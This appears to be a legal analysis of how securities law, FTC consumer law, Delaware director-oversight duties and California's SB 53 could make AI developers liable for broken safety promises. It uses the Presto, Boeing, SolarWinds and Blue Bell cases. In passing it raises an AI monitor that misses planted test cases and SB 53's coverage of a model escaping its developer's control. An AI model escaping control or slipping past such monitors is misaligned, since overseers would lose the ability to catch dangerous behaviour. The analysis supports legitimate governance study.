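In September 2026, two months before Anthropic listed, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Another senior researcher, Samuel Marks, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

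Anthropic is now listed, and current and former staff are the sort of witnesses who helped GigaCloud's investors. But these critics were objecting to the company's overall direction and the danger of future systems, and their criticism doesn't contradict a specific promise. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low. Nothing in City AM's account suggests that Anthropic had skipped a test or faked a result.

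Anthropic's reply would also be hard to challenge, because "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is a loose comparison that could be true even if every company's safeguards were weak. Massey's investors got past a motion to dismiss in a case that included Massey's claim to be safer than the industry, but Massey had also published an injury rate that they could dispute. Anthropic's investors would need comparable evidence about its safeguards and those of its competitors.

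The timing further weakens a claim. People who bought shares in November could already have read the criticism, and Anthropic had warned them about catastrophic incidents. The criticism appeared before the shares were publicly traded, so it can't have caused a fall in their public price. If the shares fall next year after someone repeats the same concerns, Anthropic will argue that investors already knew about them.

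City AM also mentions a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. That report would be more useful to investors than a general warning about superintelligence, because outsiders can find out whether the institute had access. But it would support a fraud claim only if Anthropic had told investors that the institute tested every model before release, or had said something else that the lack of access made misleading.

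Investors would have a much stronger case if a departing employee revealed that Anthropic had reported a safety test it never ran, a message showed that a senior executive knew, and the shares fell on the news. Investors could then cite the criticism from September as background, but their claim would be based on the false report of the test.

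## What the SEC has done about false AI claims

Investors rarely have inside evidence about a company's safety tests, but the SEC can subpoena documents and question staff under oath before it files a case. Since March 2024, it has brought a series of cases against companies and founders over false claims about AI. None of the main cases concerned a safety promise, but they show what the SEC would have to prove if it sued over one.

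### How an SEC case differs from an investor's

The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it. If a developer skips a safety test and its shares rise when the truth comes out, investors have no loss to recover, but the SEC can still sue. It must still show that the statement was material, and the developer would point to the rising share price as evidence that the statement didn't matter to investors.

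Some SEC charges also require no proof of scienter. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act bars sellers of securities from obtaining money through a material falsehood or half-truth. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that negligence is enough to violate it. Most courts don't let private investors sue under this section.

A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail if the chief executive signed a false report about safety tests without knowing it was false. But if the company used the report to sell shares or bonds, the SEC could argue that a careful company would have checked the test records first.

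The forward-looking safe harbour does not protect companies against the SEC, because Congress limited it to private lawsuits. A promise such as "We will test every model before release" therefore carries somewhat more risk in an SEC action than in an investor lawsuit. The SEC would still need evidence that the promise was false or misleading when the company made it. Puffery also remains a defence against the SEC, as the SolarWinds case showed.

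Most SEC cases end in a settlement in which the defendant neither admits nor denies wrongdoing. Investors can use facts from such a settlement, but they still have to prove their own case, because the SEC's findings usually aren't binding in other proceedings. Until recently, defendants who settled also had to agree not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC dropped that policy in May 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A developer could now settle a case over a misleading safety report and then publicly claim that the report was accurate.

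### The AI-washing cases

The SEC sued technology companies over products that didn't work long before it turned to AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) traces the AI cases back to Theranos, whose blood analyser could run only a few of the tests it advertised, and Nikola, which filmed a prototype vehicle rolling down a slope as if it were driving. The table shows the main AI cases from 2024 to 2026. The third column gives the SEC's findings in cases it settled by order and its allegations in the others.

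| Defendant | Claim | The truth, according to the SEC | Law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used client data to pick investments | It lacked that capability | Advisers Act, including the Marketing Rule | Censure, $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Advisers Act, including the Marketing Rule | Censure, $175,000 penalty |
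| Joonko's founder, June 2024 | Its AI recruitment business had over 100 customers | The founder had invented customers and revenue | Fraud provisions | The SEC sought penalties and a ban on running public companies |
| Kubient's chief executive, September 2024 | Its AI caught far more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | Fraud provisions and rules against lying to auditors | A year and a day in prison in a parallel criminal case |
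| Rimar, October 2024 | Its AI traded securities automatically | The AI did not exist | Fraud provisions | Over $520,000 from two individuals |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its AI removed the need for human order takers | People entered most or all of the orders | Section 17(a)(2), reporting and disclosure-control rules | Cease-and-desist order, no penalty |
| Nate's founder, April 2025 | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 | Case continuing in June 2026 |
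| GenesisAI and its founder, August 2026 | It had customers waiting and would earn up to $250 million | The waitlist did not exist and the forecasts had no reasonable basis | Section 17(a)(2) | Injunction, about $109,000 from the founder |

The SEC brought its first two cases against investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia made its false claims in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website, while Global Predictions made some of its claims on social media. The SEC was therefore willing to act on statements made outside a company's formal reports. But the Marketing Rule covers only advertising by registered investment advisers, so the SEC could not use it against an AI developer.

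The Joonko and Rimar cases were closer to ordinary fraud. Joonko's founder, Ilit Raz, allegedly gave investors fake testimonials and forged contracts and bank statements when one investor became suspicious. Rimar's chief executive and a board member raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors for an automated trading platform. Seward & Kissel (2024), a law firm, reports that the chief executive agreed to pay over $460,000 and accept a five-year ban from the securities industry.

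Presto's case is the most relevant to AI developers, because Presto was a listed company describing how well its main AI product worked. Presto Voice took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements, the company said the product eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to enter every order, and many of these workers were in the Philippines and India. A later version still needed a person about 70% of the time.

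Presto also reported that its system completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention". It counted only intervention by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila had typed in could still count as automated. One executive warned colleagues that investors didn't know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". A developer could similarly mislead investors about a safety test by reporting that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests without mentioning that a separate filter had blocked most of them.

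Although the SEC had messages like this one, it charged Presto only with negligence and imposed no fine. It considered the company's finances, its cooperation and its efforts to fix the problem. Presto began correcting its statements in October 2023, after it learned of the investigation, and by December it had disclosed that people handled every order at most of its locations. Investors had accurate information more than a year before the SEC issued its order.

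The SEC also charged Presto with having no proper system for checking its public reports, since nobody at the company was formally responsible for their accuracy. Rule 13a-15 requires listed companies to have such a system. If an AI developer's lawyers wrote its safety disclosures without asking the testing team what it had done, the SEC might use this rule even if it couldn't show that anyone had lied. The developer would cite the SolarWinds ruling, in which the judge rejected a similar charge against a company that did have procedures.

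The case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, is the first of these to head towards trial instead of a settlement. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, whose app was supposed to buy products from any online shop. He allegedly told investors that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, when its automation rate was "effectively zero". Prosecutors have also charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and he has pleaded not guilty.

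Saniger also allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, and had staff prioritise investors' orders so the app seemed to work smoothly. If an AI developer gave outside safety testers a better-protected version of a model than the one it released, the testers' report would mislead investors in much the same way.

In the newest case, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleges that the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for an online marketplace for AI models. The SEC again charged only negligence, alleging that GenesisAI and its founder "should have known" that their revenue forecasts had no reasonable basis. A prediction can therefore lead to an SEC case even without proof of intent to deceive.

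Other recent cases involve scams that used claims about AI to attract investors. In May 2026 the SEC sued a Texas resident who had allegedly promised investors huge returns from AI trading bots and spent at least $6.2 million of their money on personal expenses. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit over a fake AI trading platform for cryptocurrency that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. The SEC also won default judgments against two supposed investment advisers with "AI" in their names, including one described in the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026).

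### How close the SEC has come to a safety promise

Nearly all the main cases concern whether the AI existed, worked or belonged to the company. Joonko and GenesisAI are partial exceptions because the alleged lies were mostly about their business prospects. The SEC did not accuse any company in the main cases of misdescribing a dangerous capability, a safeguard or a safety test.

Of the SEC's cases over false AI claims, the Kubient case is the closest to one about AI safety. Kubient's chief executive, Paul Roberts, took the company public with fabricated claims about how its fraud-detection software had performed on real data. The SEC could bring much the same case against a developer that reported results from a test it had never run of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, if those results mattered to investors.

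Outside AI, the SEC has punished a company for a misleading safety statement without proving intent. Its $200 million settlement with Boeing over the 737 MAX rested on negligence. The five settlements in the table cost the defendants about $1 million in total, including repaid profits. Boeing's penalty is a better guide to what a large AI developer might face, although that case followed a fatal crash. The SEC has not brought a comparable case over a broken safety promise when no one was hurt.

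### The SEC's priorities under Paul Atkins

Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in April 2025 and has told its staff to concentrate on fraud that harms investors. The agency's enforcement actions fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC (2026) argues that the number of cases is not the best measure of its work, and it returned $731 million to investors in the 2026 fiscal year, nearly three times as much as the year before. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division has also lost hundreds of employees in two years.

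In February 2025, shortly before Atkins arrived, the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit to pursue misconduct involving AI, blockchain and cybersecurity. The unit seems to have achieved little on AI so far. In its account of the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC (2026) highlighted three emerging-technology cases. Two were about crypto investments, and the third was the case against Saniger.

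The new priorities make a safety case less likely in one respect. Gibson Dunn notes that the 2025 results included no cases over cybersecurity disclosures and controls, which were fairly common under the previous leadership. Those cases are the most similar to a suit over an AI developer's safeguards. In March 2026 the division's acting director, Sam Waldon, said the SEC was not looking for companies that "make an honest mistake, and fix it". A developer that found it had skipped a test, ran it late and corrected its report would probably fit that description.

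However, the SEC has recently begun paying more attention to AI companies. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining their disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, links this to fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies invest in their own customers or suppliers. Woodcock said his main concern was whether companies were making "accurate disclosures about material information". That could include safety, but he gave no sign that the SEC was looking for broken safety promises.

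No SEC rule specifically requires companies to report on AI safety. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) describes 2024 staff guidance on whether companies have a reasonable basis for what they say about AI's prospects. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. The Commission has not turned the guidance or the recommendation into a rule, although general requirements to disclose material risks still apply. The agency's choices will matter more if companies use its 2025 arbitration policy change to keep shareholders out of court.

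### The whistleblower complaint about OpenAI

Subpoenas help only if the SEC knows what to look for, and it would probably first learn of a skipped safety test from an employee. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting misconduct. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

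The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the SEC. The rule covers private companies too. The SEC doesn't have to show that the company misled an investor or even enforced the agreement, because the wording alone can discourage people from coming forward.

No SEC case against OpenAI appears to have followed. The agency now brings few cases of this kind, but it has not stopped. Gibson Dunn reports that in May 2026 a shoe retailer paid $148,000 because its severance agreements required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards, a term OpenAI's agreements allegedly also contained. A fine of that size would be trivial for OpenAI, so the main benefit of a case against it would be making it tell current and former staff that they are free to talk to the SEC.

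The SEC's awards can give whistleblowers a strong incentive to come forward. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the 2026 fiscal year the agency awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. But none of the settlements in the table reached $1 million, so a tip that led to a similar settlement would have earned no award.

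A safety researcher's tip also has to describe a possible violation of securities law. Reporting that a model is dangerous would not be enough, but reporting that the company told investors it had tested the model when it hadn't would be. California's SB 53 protects certain employees at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, even if no one misled investors. Either way, a tip to the authorities usually stays confidential, so it won't help private investors unless the authorities publish what they find or the employee also becomes a witness in the investors' case.

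### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has given the clearest sign of federal interest in AI companies' safety practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a request for evidence and doesn't mean either company broke the law.

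The FTC has been pursuing false claims about AI since September 2024, when it launched a campaign called Operation AI Comply. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) finds that the FTC's scrutiny has since intensified. In one case about safety, Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners, was accused of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. It settled with the FTC in November 2024, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

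The FTC can sue over a promise to consumers without identifying an investor, a sale of securities or a fall in the share price, and it doesn't need to prove an intent to deceive. It can therefore act against OpenAI without waiting for the company to sell more shares. But the promise has to matter to consumers, and a policy on securing model weights might influence very few people's choice of chatbot.

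The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose requirements on the company through a settlement order. In data-security cases it has required companies to run a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments, often for 20 years. A company that breaks such an order can face large fines. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. A similar order on safety testing would require a developer to carry out tests that it had previously only promised.

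## When directors are liable for ignoring safety risks

Shareholders can sue a company's directors over safety even if the company misled nobody. In a Caremark claim, they allege that the directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing in bad faith to oversee the company. The claim is based on what the directors knew and did, whereas a Rule 10b-5 suit or an FTC deception case is based on something the company said. Shareholders normally bring a Caremark claim as a derivative suit, so any damages go to the company.

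The claim comes from Delaware law, which governs the directors of most of the main US developers, though not those of Microsoft or SpaceX.

### Two ways to fail

Delaware courts used to expect directors to do very little to detect wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of a manufacturer had fixed prices. The state's supreme court held that the directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Chancellor William Allen took a stricter view in 1996. The health-care company Caremark had paid about $250 million after allegedly rewarding doctors for referring patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. Allen thought the case was weak and approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But he wrote that a board must try to make sure it receives information about the company's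 legal compliance.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways directors can fail. They may have "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or they may have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags (warnings serious enough to demand a response). Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

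An AI developer's board would have no reporting system if nobody were required to tell it about safety tests. The board would be ignoring a red flag if the head of safety reported that the company had released an untested model and the directors did nothing.

*Stone* shows how little a board has to do to avoid liability. Two men running a Ponzi scheme had a Tennessee branch of the bank AmSouth open accounts for their victims. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank did not report it within the time federal law required. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004, and regulators found that its compliance programme lacked adequate board oversight. The shareholders still lost, because the directors had plainly tried to create a compliance system, even though it failed. The bank had a compliance department of 19 people and a compliance officer who briefed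 the board every year, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders also conceded that no red flags had reached the directors.

Annual safety briefings to an AI developer's board are probably enough to defeat a claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, even if the briefings left out the important tests.

### Why carelessness is not enough

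Directors of a Delaware company owe it two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly, and they breach it through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they honestly believe to be the company's interests. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company adopt a charter clause excusing directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. These clauses are very common, but they can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains.

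Shareholders who prove only that a board was grossly negligent about safety will therefore usually recover nothing from the directors. They have to prove bad faith, which the court in *Stone* treated as a form of disloyalty even if the directors made no money from it. The court took its definition from an earlier case about Disney. For example, directors act in bad faith if they intend to break the law, or if they know they have a duty to act and deliberately don't.

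Suppose a developer's safety team sends the board a 90-page report, which mentions on page 74 that the company skipped a required test. If a director carelessly fails to read that far, the charter clause covers the carelessness. But a director who reads the page, understands that the company had to run the test, and decides to do nothing may be acting in bad faith. Shareholders can rarely tell which happened without seeing the board's minutes and emails.

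Allen chose a demanding test because he thought it would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards, while still encouraging them to do the job in good faith. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

### Ice cream, a cancer drug and the 737 MAX

For years, judges dismissed almost every Caremark claim. Shareholders began to do better after the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream manufacturers, which had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that was linked to three deaths (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2019). The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

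Blue Bell's managers had received test results showing listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to Skadden (2019). The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing food safety. Blue Bell replied that its managers ran a safety programme and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this was not enough, because the directors themselves had to "try" to set up a system that kept them informed, and it allowed the suit to continue.

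The court also considered it important that Blue Bell made a single product. Food safety was "mission critical" because customers who thought the ice cream was unsafe would have no reason to buy from the company. On this reasoning, Anthropic's directors would find it harder than Alphabet's to explain years of silence about model safety, because Alphabet's directors have many other large businesses to oversee.

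Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, applied *Marchand* to directors who had a reporting system but allegedly ignored its reports. Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and depended on a lung cancer drug still in trials. Under the trial's protocol, a patient's response counted only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers were also counting unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look much more effective. According to the shareholders, the directors saw reports showing this and did nothing while the company published the inflated figures. The court let the claim proceed.

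Clovis had written the trial protocol into its own plans, much as an AI developer writes a safety framework. But federal drug regulations required the company to follow the protocol when running the trial, so violating it was also illegal.

The Boeing case involved both kinds of failure. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the case to proceed in September 2021. Before the first 737 MAX crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no system for receiving employees' safety complaints. Managers sometimes raised safety with the board at their own discretion, which Zurn found inadequate for a company that builds airliners. She considered the first crash a red flag. The directors had allegedly treated it mainly as a public relations problem, and the second crash followed less than five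 months later.

The shareholders in the Boeing case also used public statements by the lead director, David Calhoun, who had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. Zurn found that the complaint showed these statements to be false, and the statements helped the shareholders argue that the directors knew what they should have been doing. A director of an AI developer who boasts about close board oversight of safety could create similar evidence.

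Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and their insurers paid. No trial ever tested the shareholders' allegations.

### Officers and automated warnings

Directors depend on managers for information, and in many of these cases the managers knew about the danger first. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, the senior managers who run a company, also owe oversight duties. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for red flags in their own areas and report them upwards. Officers can't use a charter clause as a defence in a derivative suit, but Laster still required shareholders to prove bad faith.

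A developer's chief executive must oversee the whole company, while a safety officer's duty would centre on testing and safeguards. An officer who learned that a team had skipped a required test but kept this from the board could be liable even if the directors were not.

Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors in March 2023. They had known about the harassment but had responded with new policies and training. The directors had to make an effort to address the problem, but it did not have to be quick or complete.

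Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* examines companies that use AI to decide which problems the board hears about. A board can't consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced, so a missed problem doesn't by itself show bad faith. But evidence that the software is missing problems can itself be a red flag. Suppose a developer uses one model to watch another for dangerous behaviour, and the board learns that the monitor misses half the examples planted to test it. Directors who kept relying on the monitor without asking questions would be taking a legal risk.

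### SolarWinds and the need for a broken law

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing were all subject to safety regulations. The derivative suit against SolarWinds' directors tested whether directors could be liable where no such regulations applied. The hack that led to the SEC's case over the company's website security statement also cut its share price by almost 40%, and shareholders blamed the directors for overseeing cybersecurity badly.

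The board had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity. One of them heard a single briefing, in February 2019, and planned a follow-up for January 2020 that never took place. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's public offering and the discovery of the hack.

Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Successful Caremark claims had historically involved a company breaking positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. The shareholders pointed to SEC guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks and a guide published by the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on how a company must protect its systems. Without such a law, how much effort to put into stopping hackers was a question of business risk for the board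 to decide. Delaware judges are reluctant to review those decisions after a disaster, when almost any risk looks obvious.

Glasscock also doubted that the hack was closely enough connected to the board. He cited a 2021 ruling that dismissed a similar suit against directors of the hotel company Marriott, partly because hackers had committed the crime and Marriott was their victim. SolarWinds was also the victim of a crime committed by hackers.

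However, he did not rule that a Caremark claim always needs a broken law. He called cybersecurity "mission critical" for companies that provide online services, and could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk in bad faith. The SolarWinds shareholders had not described such a case, because the committees were real, the briefing had taken place, and nobody had told the directors about the password "solarwinds123". The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a one-paragraph order in 2023, for the reasons Glasscock gave.

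Investors who sued SolarWinds over the same hack, claiming the company had misled them about its security, received $26 million. Suing over what the company said about its security worked much better than suing over the security failures themselves.

### Whether a broken safety promise is only a business risk

A safety framework that no law requires is a company policy. The board did not have to adopt it and can usually change it, so the directors can argue that departing from it is a decision about business risk. For example, they might cut a month of testing because a rival is about to release a model and the delay could lose the company its biggest customer. If guidance from the SEC and the stock exchange did not bind SolarWinds, a document that a developer wrote for itself is even less likely to count as positive law.

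The shareholders would reply that safety is mission critical to a frontier developer. Developers warn that their models could cause catastrophes, and one bad incident could ruin the business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Matera, argues that boards must supervise AI especially carefully where a company's core operations or legal compliance depend on it. The shareholders could add that the Disney definition of bad faith refers to a "known duty to act" and does not say that a statute must create the duty. A published framework sets out what the company considers necessary, so the directors can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

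Shareholders would also cite Boeing, because the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX and Zurn focused on whether the board monitored safety, not on whether the plane met each regulation. But Boeing had admitted that two of its pilots deceived the regulator, and Glasscock later described the case as a failure to monitor compliance with airplane safety regulations. On that reading, the case does little to help shareholders whose company broke only its own policy.

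The directors have the stronger argument under current law. Whether a risk is mission critical affects how closely the board must watch it, but doesn't turn a policy into a legal obligation. Glasscock dismissed the SolarWinds suit even though he accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical. Calling safety mission critical would help investors most against a developer whose board had no arrangement at all for hearing about it. Few developers are likely to be in that position, since a committee that meets occasionally is easy to set up.

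One difference from SolarWinds favours the shareholders, because an AI developer chooses to release its own model, whereas outside hackers attacked SolarWinds. If the model causes harm without anyone misusing it, the directors can't argue that the company was the victim of someone else's crime. They could still make that argument if thieves stole the model's weights.

Other laws can also support a claim against directors. If directors know that the company has abandoned its safety framework but still tells investors it follows the framework, they may be knowingly letting the company break securities law. An FTC order against the company would also support a claim, because the order is legally binding. Shareholders relied on a 2012 FTC privacy order in their suit against Meta's directors, which settled during trial in 2025.

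### What SB 53 changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers below that threshold are not covered, however capable their models are. The law's main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

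Under the Act, a large developer must publish a framework on its website explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its systems and governs itself. It must review the framework every year, according to ZwillGen. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) summarises this as a duty to "implement and publish" the framework. The penalties section expressly covers a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer may change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

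SB 53 does not tell developers which tests to run, and it covers only catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means the risk of a single incident, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The law would not normally cover a promise to protect teenagers from harmful conversations.

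The Act also bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages them or whether it complies with its framework. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban doesn't depend on investors, so the attorney general could act over a false claim of compliance even if the developer had no publicly traded shares and nobody had relied on the claim.

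Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation before the bill passed. The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty, which matters much more for a Caremark claim than the size of the penalty. Clovis's trial protocol had roughly the same status under drug regulations, since the company wrote the plan and the law required the company to follow it. A board that knowingly lets the company break its framework is knowingly letting it break the law. In a 2011 ruling on Massey Energy's mine safety violations, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", so directors can't defend their decision by showing that a $1 million penalty costs less than a delayed launch.

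Shareholders could sue even though only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, because their claim would be that the directors breached their duty to the company. They would cite the statute to show what the directors knew the company had to do. The reporting law in *Stone* and the food safety law in *Marchand* don't let private citizens sue either.

SB 53 also makes it harder for a board to stay ignorant. Large developers must give certain employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations of the Act. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. AmSouth's directors escaped liability because the warnings never reached them. If a safety researcher uses the California channel to report a skipped test, the directors should hear about it within three months.

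Akin Gump argued in March 2026 that AI regulation is too fractured to give directors a baseline they could meet and then feel safe from liability. That is still a fair description for most companies that use AI. But for the few companies that build the largest models, the SB 53 framework comes close to such a baseline.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks SB 53 but adds provisions on incident response and disclosing who owns a developer, among other things.

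Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026). The duty to adhere is what matters for a Caremark claim. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties available to the state's attorney general by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually define developers' duties much more precisely than SB 53 does, which would make violations easier to identify.

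The federal government has opposed such state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Removing SB 53 would require a court to strike it down or Congress to override it.

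A successful challenge to SB 53 would remove the positive law that shareholders need. An unsuccessful challenge could still help directors. If the company's lawyers had advised the board that SB 53 was probably invalid, and the directors honestly believed them, shareholders would struggle to prove that the directors knew they were allowing illegal conduct. Directors who never asked for advice could not use this defence.

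### A board that was told twice

Suppose a listed Delaware company has a framework that requires it to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it. In January the head of safety tells the board that the company released two models without the test. In June the head of safety reports that it has released a third untested model. The board's minutes record both reports but no decision. In September criminals use the third model to make a toxin that poisons 60 people, and the company pays $600 million to settle the victims' claims.

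If this had happened in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the shareholders would probably have lost. They could not have claimed that the board had no reporting system, because the head of safety had used it twice. The reports were clear warnings, but they warned that the company had broken its own policy rather than a law. The directors would have argued that they had accepted a business risk, as SolarWinds' directors had, and that the criminals were to blame for the poisoning.

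The blank minutes would weaken that defence. Delaware courts defer to a board's decision, including a considered decision to do nothing, but these directors don't seem to have decided anything. A sympathetic judge might regard two ignored warnings about biological weapons as the extreme case that Glasscock had in mind. But when Glasscock ruled, no Delaware court had imposed liability for failing to monitor business risk alone, so the shareholders would be asking the judge to extend the law.

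The shareholders would have had a better case in 2025 if the company had also lied. Suppose the directors signed an annual report in February stating that the company tested every model before release, though they had learned in January that this was false. The shareholders could then accuse them of knowingly letting the company mislead investors, which violates positive law. But the shareholders would also have to connect the $600 million to that violation, and the criminals did not use the model because of anything in the annual report. The company's losses from the false report itself, such as the cost of settling with investors, would be easier to recover.

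If the same events happened in 2026, the claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Each untested release would break the framework, which SB 53 legally requires the company to follow. The January report would therefore be a red flag about illegal conduct, and by June the directors would know that the conduct was continuing. Their silence would look like a conscious failure to act. The criminals' role would matter less than the hackers' role did in the SolarWinds case, because the company itself would have broken the law.

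The directors could still win at trial. They might say that the framework exempted updated versions of tested models and that they thought all three releases were updates. Or they might say they didn't know SB 53 required the company to follow its framework. This second defense would be hard to believe if the company's lawyers had briefed them on the Act, or if the head of safety's report mentioned it.

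The amount shareholders could seek would depend on what the skipped test would have found. If the test would have revealed the third model's ability to help make the toxin, they could try to recover the whole $600 million for the company. If the model would have passed, skipping the test did not cause the poisoning. The three untested releases might then have cost the company no more than $3 million in penalties, plus its legal bills and the revenue from any customers who left.

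The directors could easily have protected themselves in January by ordering the missing tests or asking managers for a plan to prevent further breaches. The McDonald's ruling suggests that even a plan that failed would probably have been enough if the board had meant it to work. The directors could also have removed the testing requirement from the framework and published their reasons. The third release would have been no safer, but it would not have broken a promise.

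The result also depends on which document contained the promise. If a company kept a voluntary policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires, as Anthropic does, and had promised the biological-weapons test only in the voluntary policy, skipping the test in 2026 would not by itself violate the framework. The shareholders would again have to argue that a broken policy is more than a business risk.

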